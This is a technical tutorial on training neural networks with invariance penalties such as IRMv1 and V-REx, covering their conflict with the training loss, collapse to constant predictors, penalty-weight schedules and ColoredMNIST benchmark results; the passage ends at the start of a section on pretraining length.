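# Training with invariance penalties: optimization conflicts, penalty schedules and multi-objective methods

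## What an invariance penalty is and how it is tested

An invariance penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that pushes the network to rely only on features whose relation to the correct answer stays the same across different conditions. Researchers use such penalties to help models work on data that differ systematically from their training data, a problem called out-of-distribution generalization. Most of this work builds on invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in a 2019 paper of the same name.

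Their opening example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can classify nearly every training picture correctly from the background alone. A network that does this fails on a cow standing on a beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same wherever the photograph is taken. The background is a spurious feature because its relation to the label changes from place to place.

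Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average prediction loss over all the training data. Using the background lowers that loss very well, so ERM does not favor the shape. IRM therefore needs extra information, which it takes from environments. An environment is a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Suppose cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of the pictures from another. The link between cows and green is strong in both, but the difference in its strength indicates that the background is unreliable. Shuffling the two sets together, which is common practice, removes this information. Two random halves of a dataset share one distribution, so comparing them gives no information about invariance, and splitting along an arbitrary variable can create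 new spurious correlations.

A small regression problem from the same paper illustrates this numerically. Let $X_1$ be random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus independent noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Regressing $Y$ on both variables gives $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in an environment with $\sigma^2=10$ and 0.95 in one with $\sigma^2=20$. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. The second regression fits the training data less well, but it is the only one of the two whose error stays bounded if a later environment makes $X_2$ extremely large.

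### From a two-level problem to a penalty

It helps to divide the network into a featurizer $\Phi$, which computes a representation of the input, and a classifier $w$, which predicts the label from that representation. Write $R^e$ for the risk in environment $e$, the average loss on data from that environment. The original IRM problem is then

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\,R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

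The goal is to find a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment and, among such representations, to choose the one that predicts best. A representation that encodes the background fails the first condition because the probability that a green background means a cow differs between countries, so each country would need its own classifier.

The problem has two levels because every constraint contains a minimization. Each time the featurizer changes, the best classifier for each environment changes too, so an exact method would have to find all the classifiers again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty and minimized the training loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight λ.

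The obvious penalty is the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for environment $e$. It behaves badly even in linear regression. As the featurizer shrinks a spurious coordinate towards zero, the best-fitting classifier enlarges its coefficient to compensate, so the penalty jumps at exactly the point where the representation becomes invariant. Worse, it approaches zero when the featurizer inflates the spurious coordinate. The gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ is a smoother measure, since it vanishes when $w$ is optimal. That leaves a loophole. The network can scale the representation down and the classifier up by the same factor, which leaves every prediction unchanged and drives the penalty to zero. Fixing the classifier closes it, and for linear models a single fixed number is enough. The result is IRMv1:

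$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ stands for the whole network, including its output, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The derivative measures how scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would change the risk in environment $e$. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling the outputs would not reduce the risk in any of them. This condition is weaker than the original one, and Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that some non-invariant predictors meet it.

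Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear data with $d$ input dimensions and a representation of rank $r$, invariance across roughly $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently varied training environments implies invariance across all environments. They had no such theorem for the nonlinear networks that people train in practice, often on two or three environments. The evidence for using the penalty on these networks comes from experiments.

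*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, V-REx, which is the variance of the risks:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $m$ is the number of training environments, and λ is again the penalty weight (the paper writes β). When λ is zero, the objective is ERM. The reasoning behind the penalty is that a network that uses the background does better in environments where the background is more reliable, so its risks differ between environments. Some code averages the risks instead of summing them as here, and for V-REx this changes the penalty's relative strength at a given λ by a factor of $m$, so published weights are not directly comparable between the two versions.

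With two environments, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between the risks, so it shrinks whether the higher risk falls or the lower one rises. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which considers the penalty for language models, shows that a training step can therefore lower the whole objective while raising the risk in the context with the most reliable supervision. The V-REx paper accepts some of this, since a network may have to do worse in its best environment before it stops relying on a spurious feature. But when one environment is inherently noisier than another, equal risks are the wrong target, and V-REx performs poorly while IRMv1 does better. V-REx does better when the mix of inputs also shifts between environments.

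Other penalties compare gradients across environments. IGA and Fish bring the environments' mean gradients closer together, and *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) matches the variances of the gradients.

### The two-bit model and ColoredMNIST

Kamath and colleagues reduced the problem to two bits to see what the penalties do. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each bit equals the label unless it is flipped. The invariant bit $X_1$ is flipped with probability α, which is the same in all environments, and the spurious bit $X_2$ is flipped with probability β, which varies by environment. The pair (α, β) completely describes an environment.

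In this example, α = 0.25 and the two training environments have β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. The spurious bit is the more accurate predictor in both, but in a test environment with β = 0.9 it is wrong 90% of the time. The table compares three rules using half the squared error as the loss, and the IRMv1 column sums over the two training environments.

| Rule | Risk, β = 0.1 | Risk, β = 0.2 | Risk in test, β = 0.9 | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty |
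|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM solution (mostly follows $X_2$) | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 | 0.0036 | 0.0026 |
| Invariant rule, $0.5\,X_1$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant output 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both penalties are higher for the ERM solution than for the invariant rule, but only slightly. Moving from the ERM solution to the invariant rule adds 0.314 to the summed training risks and lowers the IRMv1 penalty by 0.0036, so λ has to exceed about 87 before the objective favors the invariant rule. For V-REx, the threshold is about 120. Other losses give other thresholds, but this difference in scale explains why people use such large weights. The constant output in the last row satisfies both penalties perfectly, so only the training loss distinguishes it from the invariant rule.

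ColoredMNIST is the same problem with pictures. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Colour the digit red for label 1 and green for label 0, but let the colour disagree with the final label at a rate of 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

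Shape corresponds to the invariant bit and colour to the spurious one. A quarter of the labels don't match the digit, so a rule that ignores colour has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. A rule that uses only colour has an average accuracy of 85% in training and 10% in the test.

Kamath and colleagues also used a second setting, in which shape predicts better than colour. The label noise drops to 0.1 and colour disagrees with the label at rates of 0.2 and 0.25 in training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the two datasets ColoredMNIST-025 and ColoredMNIST-01, after their label noise. Chen, Zhou and colleagues measured both in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), averaging ten runs:

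| Test accuracy under shift (%) | Original (label noise 0.25) | Variant (label noise 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible invariant rule | 75 | 90 |
| Oracle | 72.2 | 86.5 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

The oracle is a network that is given the digits without their colours, and its score is the practical upper limit. On the original dataset, a network that has learned nothing scores 50%, far above ERM, so a score near 50% does not indicate partial success. The variant makes this failure visible because ERM scores 73.3% there, well above 50%.

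In the two-bit model with this variant's flip rates, the ERM solution gives the same yes-or-no answers as the invariant rule and differs only in confidence, so it would score 90% in the test. Real networks trained with ERM reach 73.3%. Evidently colour still determines their answers on many images, which leaves errors for a penalty to correct even when the invariant feature is the stronger one.

### Tests on natural data

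Colour on a digit is an artificial shift, and Koh, Sagawa and colleagues warned in *WILDS* (2020) that robustness to artificial shifts need not carry over to real ones. Their benchmark has ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as new hospitals, new camera traps and later years. One of its tasks, Camelyon17, is to decide whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour tissue. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives the split as 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and 85,054 test patches from a different one. Scores on Camelyon17 vary widely between runs. In the 2022 comparison by Chen and colleagues, ERM reached 70.3% with a spread of 6.4 points and IRMv1 reached 64.2% with a spread of 8.1, so a gap of a few points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

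*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software testbed. Its first release ran nine algorithms on seven image datasets under three rules for choosing among finished runs.

### What the practitioner has to decide

The formulas leave several choices open, including the starting representation, which is what the network has learned before the penalty takes effect. The feature-learning paper by Chen and colleagues trained IRMv1 on frozen representations for the original ColoredMNIST and got 59.8% with ordinary ERM features, but 70.6% with a representation deliberately made richer.

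*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) studies text classification with actors' names as the shortcut. Raising the penalty weight λ from 10 to 100 reduced the measured reliance on the names from 0.146 to 0.049, but it also reduced accuracy under shift from 0.745 to 0.704.

A network can be too small or too large for an invariance penalty to work. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a label equal to the square of its input. A linear model is too small to express that relation, so the only invariant rule it can learn is to output zero. A very large network can reduce the penalty to zero on the training data while still using the spurious feature.

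The optimizer is also a choice. One can add the penalty to the training loss with a fixed weight and run ordinary gradient descent, or use a method that treats the loss and the penalty as separate objectives and adjusts their balance at every step.

Finally, someone has to choose which of the finished runs to keep, usually without any data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a rule for this choice is incomplete. On ColoredMNIST, the choice strongly affects the measured accuracy. When Chen and colleagues (2022) applied the DomainBed protocol and kept the runs with the best validation accuracy in the training environments, IRMv1 scored 9.9% in the environment with reversed colours. It had scored 67.3% under the evaluation set-up of the original IRM paper.

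## How the penalty conflicts with the training loss and produces a constant predictor

As the two-bit example showed, a network that outputs zero for every image makes both the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties zero. The V-REx penalty is zero because every example has the same loss, so the risks have no variance. For IRMv1, multiplying an output of zero by the dummy multiplier $w$ still gives zero, so changing $w$ doesn't change the risk.

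Arjovsky and colleagues noted that a representation equal to zero makes every linear classifier optimal in every environment, and they relied on the training loss to exclude this solution. They were right about which solution has the lowest objective, but gradient descent changes a network in small steps that each lower the objective, so it can stop near the constant output even though a better solution exists further away. They saw a sign of this in the linear case with squared loss, where the predictors that satisfy the penalty form several disconnected pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor, and they concluded that the result depends on the starting point.

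### The barrier between zero and the invariant rule

ColoredMNIST is simple enough to work this out exactly. The numbers below are calculated for idealized rules, not measured on trained networks. They use the original dataset's flip rates, so shape predicts the label correctly on 75% of training images, and colour does so on 90% in one environment and 80% in the other. The loss is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the size of the model's output (its logit), taken as positive when the output's sign matches the label and negative otherwise. Losses and penalties are averages over the two training environments.

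Suppose the network uses shape alone and outputs a logit of size $a$, positive for one group of digits and negative for the other. Its risk is the same in both environments:

$$R(a)=0.75\log(1+e^{-a})+0.25\log(1+e^{a}),\qquad R'(a)=\sigma(a)-0.75.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. Multiplying the output by $w$ and differentiating at $w=1$ gives the scalar gradient that IRMv1 squares:

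$$g(a)=a\,(\sigma(a)-0.75).$$

The penalty is zero at $a=0$, where the network's output is constant and the risk is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$. It is zero again at $a=\ln 3\approx 1.10$, where the network follows the invariant rule, assigns a probability of 75% to its answers, and has a risk of 0.562. Moving from the constant output to the invariant rule therefore lowers the risk by 0.13.

On the way, $g$ is not zero. It is largest in size at $a\approx 0.52$, where it equals −0.064 and the penalty is 0.0041. That looks negligible, but λ multiplies it. The derivative of the full objective $R+\lambda g^2$ is

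$$(\sigma(a)-0.75)\,\big[1-2\lambda h(a)\big],\qquad h(a)=a(0.75-\sigma(a))-a^2\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a)).$$

The first factor is negative up to $\ln 3$, so the objective falls wherever the bracket is positive. The largest value of $h$ is 0.0316, at $a\approx 0.26$, so the bracket is positive everywhere if λ is below about 16. For larger λ, the objective rises along part of the path, and a local minimum appears between zero and the rise.

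| Penalty weight λ | Logit at the local minimum | Height of the barrier | Improvement available beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 4.0 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 41 | 0.13 |

When all outputs are tiny, the loss is about $\ln 2 - M/2$, where $M$ is the mean margin, and the scalar gradient is about $-M/2$. The objective is then about $\ln 2 - M/2+\lambda M^2/4$, which has its minimum at $M=1/\lambda$. A shape rule is right on 75% of images and wrong on 25%, so its mean margin is half its logit, and the logit at the minimum is about $2/\lambda$.

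A real network can change its outputs in many more ways than this, and some routes may avoid the barrier, but they are narrow. If the steps are small enough that the objective never rises, a network whose objective starts near 0.693 with λ at 10,000 has to keep its scalar gradient below about 0.008 throughout training, roughly an eighth of the peak on the shape path. This fits the experiments in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022), where all nine methods failed from random initialization. It also fits a theorem by Chen, Huang and colleagues that, in a simplified network, IRMv1 learns no features when training starts from scratch.

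Lowering λ enough to remove the barrier also makes the objective favour colour, the spurious feature, over shape. A network that uses colour alone, with a logit of size $b$, has an average penalty of $b^2[(\sigma(b)-0.85)^2+0.0025]$. Its best total objective is lower than that of the shape rule until λ reaches about 19.5. The local minimum near zero appears at λ = 16, so on these one-feature paths, every λ that favours shape over colour also creates that minimum.

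The problem is worse when the predictor uses both features. The ERM solution combines shape and colour and has a loss of only 0.354, and λ has to exceed about 62 before the shape rule has a lower objective than that solution.

### V-REx has no barrier but is steep wherever colour is involved

With V-REx, the two risks are equal at every value of $a$ on the shape path, so the penalty stays at zero and the objective falls smoothly from 0.693 to 0.562. The gradient plots in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* show more generally that, as the two risks become equal, the direction of descent curves smoothly towards lowering both.

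The risks of a colour rule with logit $b$, by contrast, differ by $0.1b$, so their variance is $0.0025b^2$. At λ = 10,000 the penalty is $25b^2$. Its second derivative is 50, while the training loss's is at most 0.25. Gradient descent becomes unstable when its step size exceeds 2 divided by the second derivative, so the largest stable step size is about 0.04 in the colour direction, compared with 8 for shape alone. A network trained with one step size for both therefore has to learn shape in steps about 200 times smaller than shape alone would allow.

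This assumes that the network can adjust shape and colour separately, which is unlikely early in training. Suppose instead that its only useful hidden feature adds the two, so that the output is $t(X_1+X_2)$, where $X_1$ is the shape bit and $X_2$ is the colour bit. Near $t=0$, the training loss falls at a rate of 0.6 per unit of $t$ and the penalty is about $0.0025\lambda t^2$. At λ = 10,000, the penalty rises as fast as the training loss falls when $t\approx 0.012$. The largest logit is then 0.024 and the training loss is 0.686, barely better than random guessing. No larger $t$ gives a better solution, so the network can improve only by changing its featurizer until it represents shape and colour separately.

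Experiments suggest that V-REx is somewhat easier to train than IRMv1 but still hard. The V-REx paper made three versions of ColoredMNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between environments, and tried 340 random hyperparameter settings for each level of imbalance. In the most imbalanced versions, IRMv1 never did better than chance. V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials at the levels the paper reports for the three versions. A model can fail to beat chance because it collapsed to a constant predictor or because it relied on colour, and these counts do not show which happened.

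V-REx has its own weakness when the environments are similar. Its variance penalty shrinks with the square of the difference between the flip rates, so replacing rates of 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.11 makes the penalty on a given colour logit 100 times smaller. When Chen and colleagues varied the second flip rate in this way, the accuracy of V-REx dropped more sharply than that of IRMv1 as the environments became more alike. They attribute this to the variance's vanishing gradient, and add that noisy estimates from small batches weaken the gradient further. A λ that works for one pair of environments may therefore be far too small for another.

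### Measuring the conflict between the two gradients

Two objectives conflict at a given point when the inner product of their gradients is negative. The gradients then form an angle of more than 90 degrees, and a small gradient descent step on one objective increases the other. Researchers usually report the cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths and lies between −1 and 1.

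Papers apply this test to different pairs of gradients. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) compares the gradients of different environments. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) compares the gradient from training on all inputs with the gradient from the stable inputs alone, and finds that the two rarely oppose each other. Neither comparison shows whether a penalty conflicts with the training loss.

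For the training loss $L$ and the penalty $P$, a step of size η down the gradient of $L+\lambda P$ changes the loss by approximately

$$-\eta\left(\|\nabla L\|^2+\lambda\,\langle\nabla L,\nabla P\rangle\right).$$

If the inner product $\langle\nabla L,\nabla P\rangle$ is negative, the loss rises once λ exceeds $\|\nabla L\|^2/|\langle\nabla L,\nabla P\rangle|$. On the shape path of the worked example, the IRMv1 penalty conflicts with the loss for logits from 0 to 0.52. From 0.52 to $\ln 3$, both decrease together. The conflict therefore affects a network that has learned little, and on this path it ends once the network uses shape confidently enough.

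Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the penalty and the training loss in real training. They tested seven penalties, including IRMv1, V-REx, IGA and Fishr, at a range of penalty weights, and averaged the similarity over the 50 epochs after ERM pretraining. The similarity tended to be low for all seven, and they concluded that conflict is general among such methods. Because the measurement began only after pretraining, it is weaker evidence about collapse from a random start. The average also does not show at which steps the inner product was negative.

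Some conflict remains even when the penalty works. In the original ColoredMNIST experiment, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and IRMv1 only 70.8%, because ignoring colour lowers training accuracy. At the invariant rule, the penalty is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, but the gradient of the training loss is nonzero. Raising the colour logit slightly from zero lowers the loss at a rate of 0.26 per unit. With a finite λ, the minimum of the objective is therefore slightly away from the invariant rule. For V-REx in the worked example, the remaining colour logit is about 0.09 at λ = 1,000 and 0.009 at λ = 10,000, compared with 1.10 for shape.

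Zhang and colleagues tested how stable the invariant rule is. They started networks from weights trained on images without the colour feature, then trained them on the coloured data with the largest penalty weight in each method's search range. For all six methods they report, test accuracy moved away from its starting value as the networks learned to use colour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties may be too weak or that non-invariant networks may also satisfy them.

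The choice of optimizer may also contribute. Adam, a common optimizer, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so it takes relatively large steps when the gradients are small. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with plain stochastic gradient descent. On the variant with 10% label noise, V-REx then stayed at the invariant solution, while IRMv1 and IGA still left it. Chen and colleagues attribute V-REx's result partly to its variance penalty having almost no gradient at that solution, so the result does not show that V-REx would return a network to the solution after it had drifted away.

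### How scale makes a penalty small without invariance

Collapse is one case of a more general weakness, which is that the size of a gradient penalty depends on the scale of the representation. Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, analyse this for squared loss. Let $w_e^*$ be the best linear classifier for environment $e$, and let $I_e=\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$ be the Gram matrix, which records how large each coordinate of the representation is and how the coordinates vary together. Three natural penalties differ only in how they use this matrix:

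- $\|w-w_e^*\|^2$ is the squared distance between the classifiers.
- $\|I_e^{1/2}(w-w_e^*)\|^2$ is the excess risk, the amount by which $w$ does worse than the best classifier.
- $\|I_e(w-w_e^*)\|^2$ is a quarter of the squared gradient, the quantity behind IRMv1.

Multiplying the representation by γ and dividing the classifiers by γ leaves the excess risk unchanged, but it multiplies the distance penalty by $1/\gamma^2$ and the gradient penalty by $\gamma^2$. At γ = 0.01, the gradient penalty falls by a factor of 10,000, which is enough to cancel a penalty weight of 10,000. IRMv1 uses a fixed classifier because of this loophole.

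The regression problem from the original IRM paper illustrates the difference. In the environment with $\sigma^2=10$, suppose the representation is $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ scales the spurious variable $X_2$, and the classifier uses only the invariant coordinate $X_1$.

| Penalty | $c=1$ | $c=0.01$ | $c=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1.65 | 8,265 | 0 |
| Excess risk | 9.09 | 9.09 | 0 |
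| Quarter of the squared gradient | 100 | 0.01 | 0 |

At $c=0.01$ the representation still contains all the information in $X_2$, and a classifier could recover it by multiplying that coordinate by 100, but the gradient penalty is almost zero. The penalty does decrease smoothly as $c$ approaches 0, so gradient descent can reduce it. The excess risk does not depend on scale, but with this fixed classifier it is the same for every nonzero $c$, so its gradient with respect to $c$ is zero and gradient descent cannot use it to move $c$ towards 0.

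Khezeli and colleagues show that the gradient penalty lies between the excess risk multiplied by the smallest eigenvalue of $I_e$ and the excess risk multiplied by the largest. When the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, a classifier can be far from optimal and still have a tiny gradient.

The penalty still depends on scale when the classifier is fixed at 1, because the representation is then the output itself and $I_e$ is a single number, the mean squared output. For squared loss, the penalty is proportional to the mean squared output multiplied by the amount that the best rescaling would reduce the risk. For example, a shape rule on ColoredMNIST could have output $aX_1$. As $a$ approaches zero, the reduction in risk from the best rescaling approaches 0.25, so the network is far from optimal. But the penalty approaches zero because the mean squared output is $a^2$.

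A second counterexample involves a feature that is large but rarely active. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, construct a network that uses only invariant features when an input's spurious features lie near the centres of the training data, and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. With Gaussian data, an input falls outside these regions with a probability of at most

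$$p=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{d_e}{8}\min\{\varepsilon-1,(\varepsilon-1)^2\}\right),$$

where $d_e$ is the number of spurious dimensions and ε sets the size of the regions. For 100 dimensions and ε = 2, $p$ is below four in a million. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$, up to a factor that depends on the noise and the centres. But if a test environment is centred far enough from the training data, nearly all its inputs fall outside the regions and the network behaves like ERM. Khezeli and colleagues show that $I_e$ is badly conditioned here too, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is vastly greater than its smallest.

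One proposed remedy, IRMv2, uses the excess risk as the penalty. Another, IRMv1A, keeps the gradient penalty but increases its weight when the smallest eigenvalue is small. IRMv2 does better than IRMv1 on a linear version of the cow-and-camel problem, with errors of 0.35 and 0.23 in two of the three environments, compared with 0.52 and 0.47 for IRMv1.

The ColoredMNIST results do not support this. When runs were chosen using data from the test environment, accuracy under reversed colours was 63.3% for IRMv1, 50.2% for IRMv1A, 20.9% for IRMv2 and 12.4% for ERM. IRMv2 evidently still relied on colour. IRMv1A's spread of only 0.1 points around 50.2% is what one would expect if its networks had collapsed.

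### Recognizing collapse in the training logs

The ideal values for the original ColoredMNIST show which quantities separate collapse from the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Training loss | Training accuracy | IRMv1 penalty | Size of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 0.693 | about 50% | near 0 | near 0 |
| ERM solution (shape and colour) | 0.354 | 85% | 0.0033 | 0.6 or 2.8 |
| Invariant rule | 0.562 | 75% | 0 | 1.1 |

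The training loss, unlike the penalty, can distinguish collapse from success. If the loss rises to about 0.693 when the penalty starts and stays there in every environment, the network has almost certainly collapsed. A histogram of the logits can confirm this. In the worked example, the logits are around 0.0002 at λ = 10,000, so the histogram shows a single spike at zero.

Accuracy is less reliable because it depends only on the sign of the output. A logit of magnitude 0.0002 whose sign always matches the shape would still classify 75% of the images correctly. In a real network, a constant offset slightly larger than 0.0002 is enough to give every image the same sign, which reduces accuracy to about 50% on balanced classes.

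Reference values differ between datasets. With ten equally common classes, a uniform guess has a loss of $\ln 10=2.30$. If 90% of the labels belong to one class in every environment, a network can also satisfy IRMv1 by always predicting a 90% probability for that class. Its loss is then 0.325 and its accuracy is 90%, which is high only because the class is that common.

Two details of the original code can obscure the signs of a constant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample program multiplies the training loss by 0.00001 instead of multiplying the penalty by 100,000. The total objective is therefore close to zero whatever the network has learned, and one has to log the unscaled loss separately. The program also estimates the squared gradient as the product of gradients computed on two separate halves of the data. This estimate is unbiased but can be negative, so a logged penalty that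 fluctuates around zero does not indicate a fault.

A published average can also make networks that learned colour look as if they had collapsed to a constant predictor. In the DomainBed results of Khezeli and colleagues, with runs chosen by validation accuracy in the training environments, IRMv1 averaged 51.8% accuracy on ColoredMNIST. Its accuracies in the three test environments were 72.5%, 72.9% and 9.9%, so the networks had learned colour very well.

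## Choosing the penalty weight, its starting time and the batch size

A large penalty tends to keep a randomly initialized network near the constant output because of the barrier around zero. Most practitioners therefore train on the training loss alone until the network has learned some features, then make the penalty large. They must choose the final penalty weight λ, the step at which λ rises, and the batch size.

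### The usual procedure

1. Train with λ at 0 or 1 for a fixed number of steps.
2. Raise λ to its final value, either in one jump or along a ramp.
3. From that step on, divide the whole objective by λ.
4. At the same step, reset the optimizer's moving averages, for example by creating a new optimizer.
5. Continue training, often at a lower learning rate.

Starting with λ at 0 or 1 makes little difference. In the worked example from the previous section, the ERM solution has a training loss of 0.354 and an IRMv1 penalty of 0.0033, so at λ = 1 the penalty adds less than 1% to the objective.

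The original IRM code raises λ from 1 to its final value in a single step, although the name of the setting, "penalty anneal iters", suggests a gradual change. A jump is simpler to tune than a ramp because it only needs a starting time, while a ramp also needs a length and a shape. With a ramp, the gradients grow slowly enough for the optimizer to adapt, and the log shows at which weight the training loss starts to rise. However, a ramp spends time at weights that are too small to be useful. In the worked example, λ has to exceed about 62 before the invariant rule has a lower objective than the ERM solution. A ramp that goes from 1 to 100,000 by a constant factor per step spends 36% of its length below that value, and the network can keep learning colour during that time.

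Dividing by λ keeps the gradients in a reasonable range, according to a comment in the code. With plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by λ. Without the division, a step size that suits the training loss would be far too large for a penalty multiplied by 100,000. With Adam, which rescales its own steps, the division matters mainly just after the jump, before Adam's averages have adjusted.

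Weight decay shrinks the network's weights during training. The original program includes it in the objective, so dividing the objective by λ also divides the weight decay term. Many people instead set weight decay as an option of the optimizer, which the division doesn't affect. With plain gradient descent, it then becomes λ times stronger relative to the training loss.

Resetting Adam helps because its two averages adjust to a change in gradient size at different speeds. By default, Adam averages roughly the last 10 gradients to set the direction of a step and roughly the last 1,000 squared gradients to set its size. If the gradients suddenly become much larger and stay that way, the first average adjusts within a few steps but the second takes much longer, so the steps are too large in the meantime. A short calculation shows they can reach 2.8 times their normal size after a jump at step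 190, and 4.2 times after a jump at step 500. If dividing by λ makes the gradients smaller than before, the steps are too small for hundreds of updates. A reset removes both problems, but the first step after it moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small the gradient is.

That is one reason to lower the learning rate at the same time. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), which proposes minimizing a high quantile of the risks across environments, reports that a lower learning rate after ERM pretraining seems to stabilize training. It also suggests that plain pretraining can probably replace more delicate schedules for the penalty weight. It presents both as observations that still need their own experiments. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats them word for word with the same experimental settings, so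 it adds no independent evidence.

### Settings in published code

For the original ColoredMNIST experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues chose their settings by a random search over 50 trials. According to Ramé and colleagues, the chosen settings raise λ to 91,257.19 at step 190 of 501, with a learning rate of 0.00049 and 390 units in each hidden layer. The many digits in these values come from the random draw and have no special meaning. Every update uses all 50,000 training images, 25,000 from each environment, so each step is one epoch.

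The V-REx paper kept all these settings and replaced only the penalty. Ramé and colleagues did the same with Fishr and measured test accuracies of 65.6% for IRMv1, 67.2% for V-REx and 71.2% for Fishr. The schedule therefore worked for two penalties it had not been tuned for. Their plot for Fishr shows a successful switch. After step 190, the gap between the two training risks closes, training accuracy falls and test accuracy rises.

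The same settings gave a different result when Ramé and colleagues removed the label noise, so that shape predicted the label perfectly. IRMv1 reached 82.2%, below ERM's 91.8%, while V-REx reached 95.3%. They attribute IRMv1's poor result to a known weakness of IRM when the invariant feature is fully predictive. If that is the cause, a different schedule might not help.

Other work on ColoredMNIST uses different values. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), which compares how much data the two approaches need, kept the switch at step 190 but used batches of 512.

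| Source | Step at which λ rises | Total steps | Final λ | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IRM code | 190 | 501 | 91,257 | All images |
| Kamath and colleagues | 50 to 250 | 501 | 100 to 1,000,000 | All images |
| *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* | 190 | 1,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 512 |
| *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* | 400 | 600 | 50 to 5,000 | 25,000 |

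A step number means little without the batch size. By step 190, a network has processed 9.5 million images, counting repeats, if each update uses all 50,000 images, but only about 100,000 if each update uses a batch of 512. The training loss at the switch is more useful to report than the step number.

If the total training length is fixed, a later start also leaves less time under the penalty. In the search by Kamath and colleagues, a run that switches at step 50 has about 450 steps left, and one that switches at step 250 has about 250. A difference between their results could come from either the longer pretraining or the shorter penalized phase.

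DomainBed, the testbed by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, has to cover many datasets with one search range. Its default for IRM is λ = 100 from step 500 of 5,000, and it resets Adam at that step. Its random search draws λ between 0.1 and 100,000 and the starting step between 1 and 10,000, both evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 7.5% of the draws therefore start the penalty after training has ended. If the threshold of 62 from the worked example applied, 46% of the draws would have too small a weight. Only about half of the usual 20 trials would then test a penalty that could favour the invariant rule.

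Too large a penalty weight can make the network give the same output for every image. This was the most common failure in *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt on GitHub to reproduce the ColoredMNIST result, and the network did not recover from it. The reproduction reached a test accuracy above 60% after a search over many settings, but training remained quite unstable across random seeds.

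### How the length of pretraining changes the result

Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the starting time. They trained nine methods (IRMv1, V-REx, IGA, Fish, Fishr, CLOvE, Spectral Decoupling, RSC and LfF) on the original ColoredMNIST after 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs of ERM pretraining. Some of these methods do not compare environments. Spectral Decoupling, for example, penalizes large logits, and RSC hides the features with the largest gradients so that the network has to use others.

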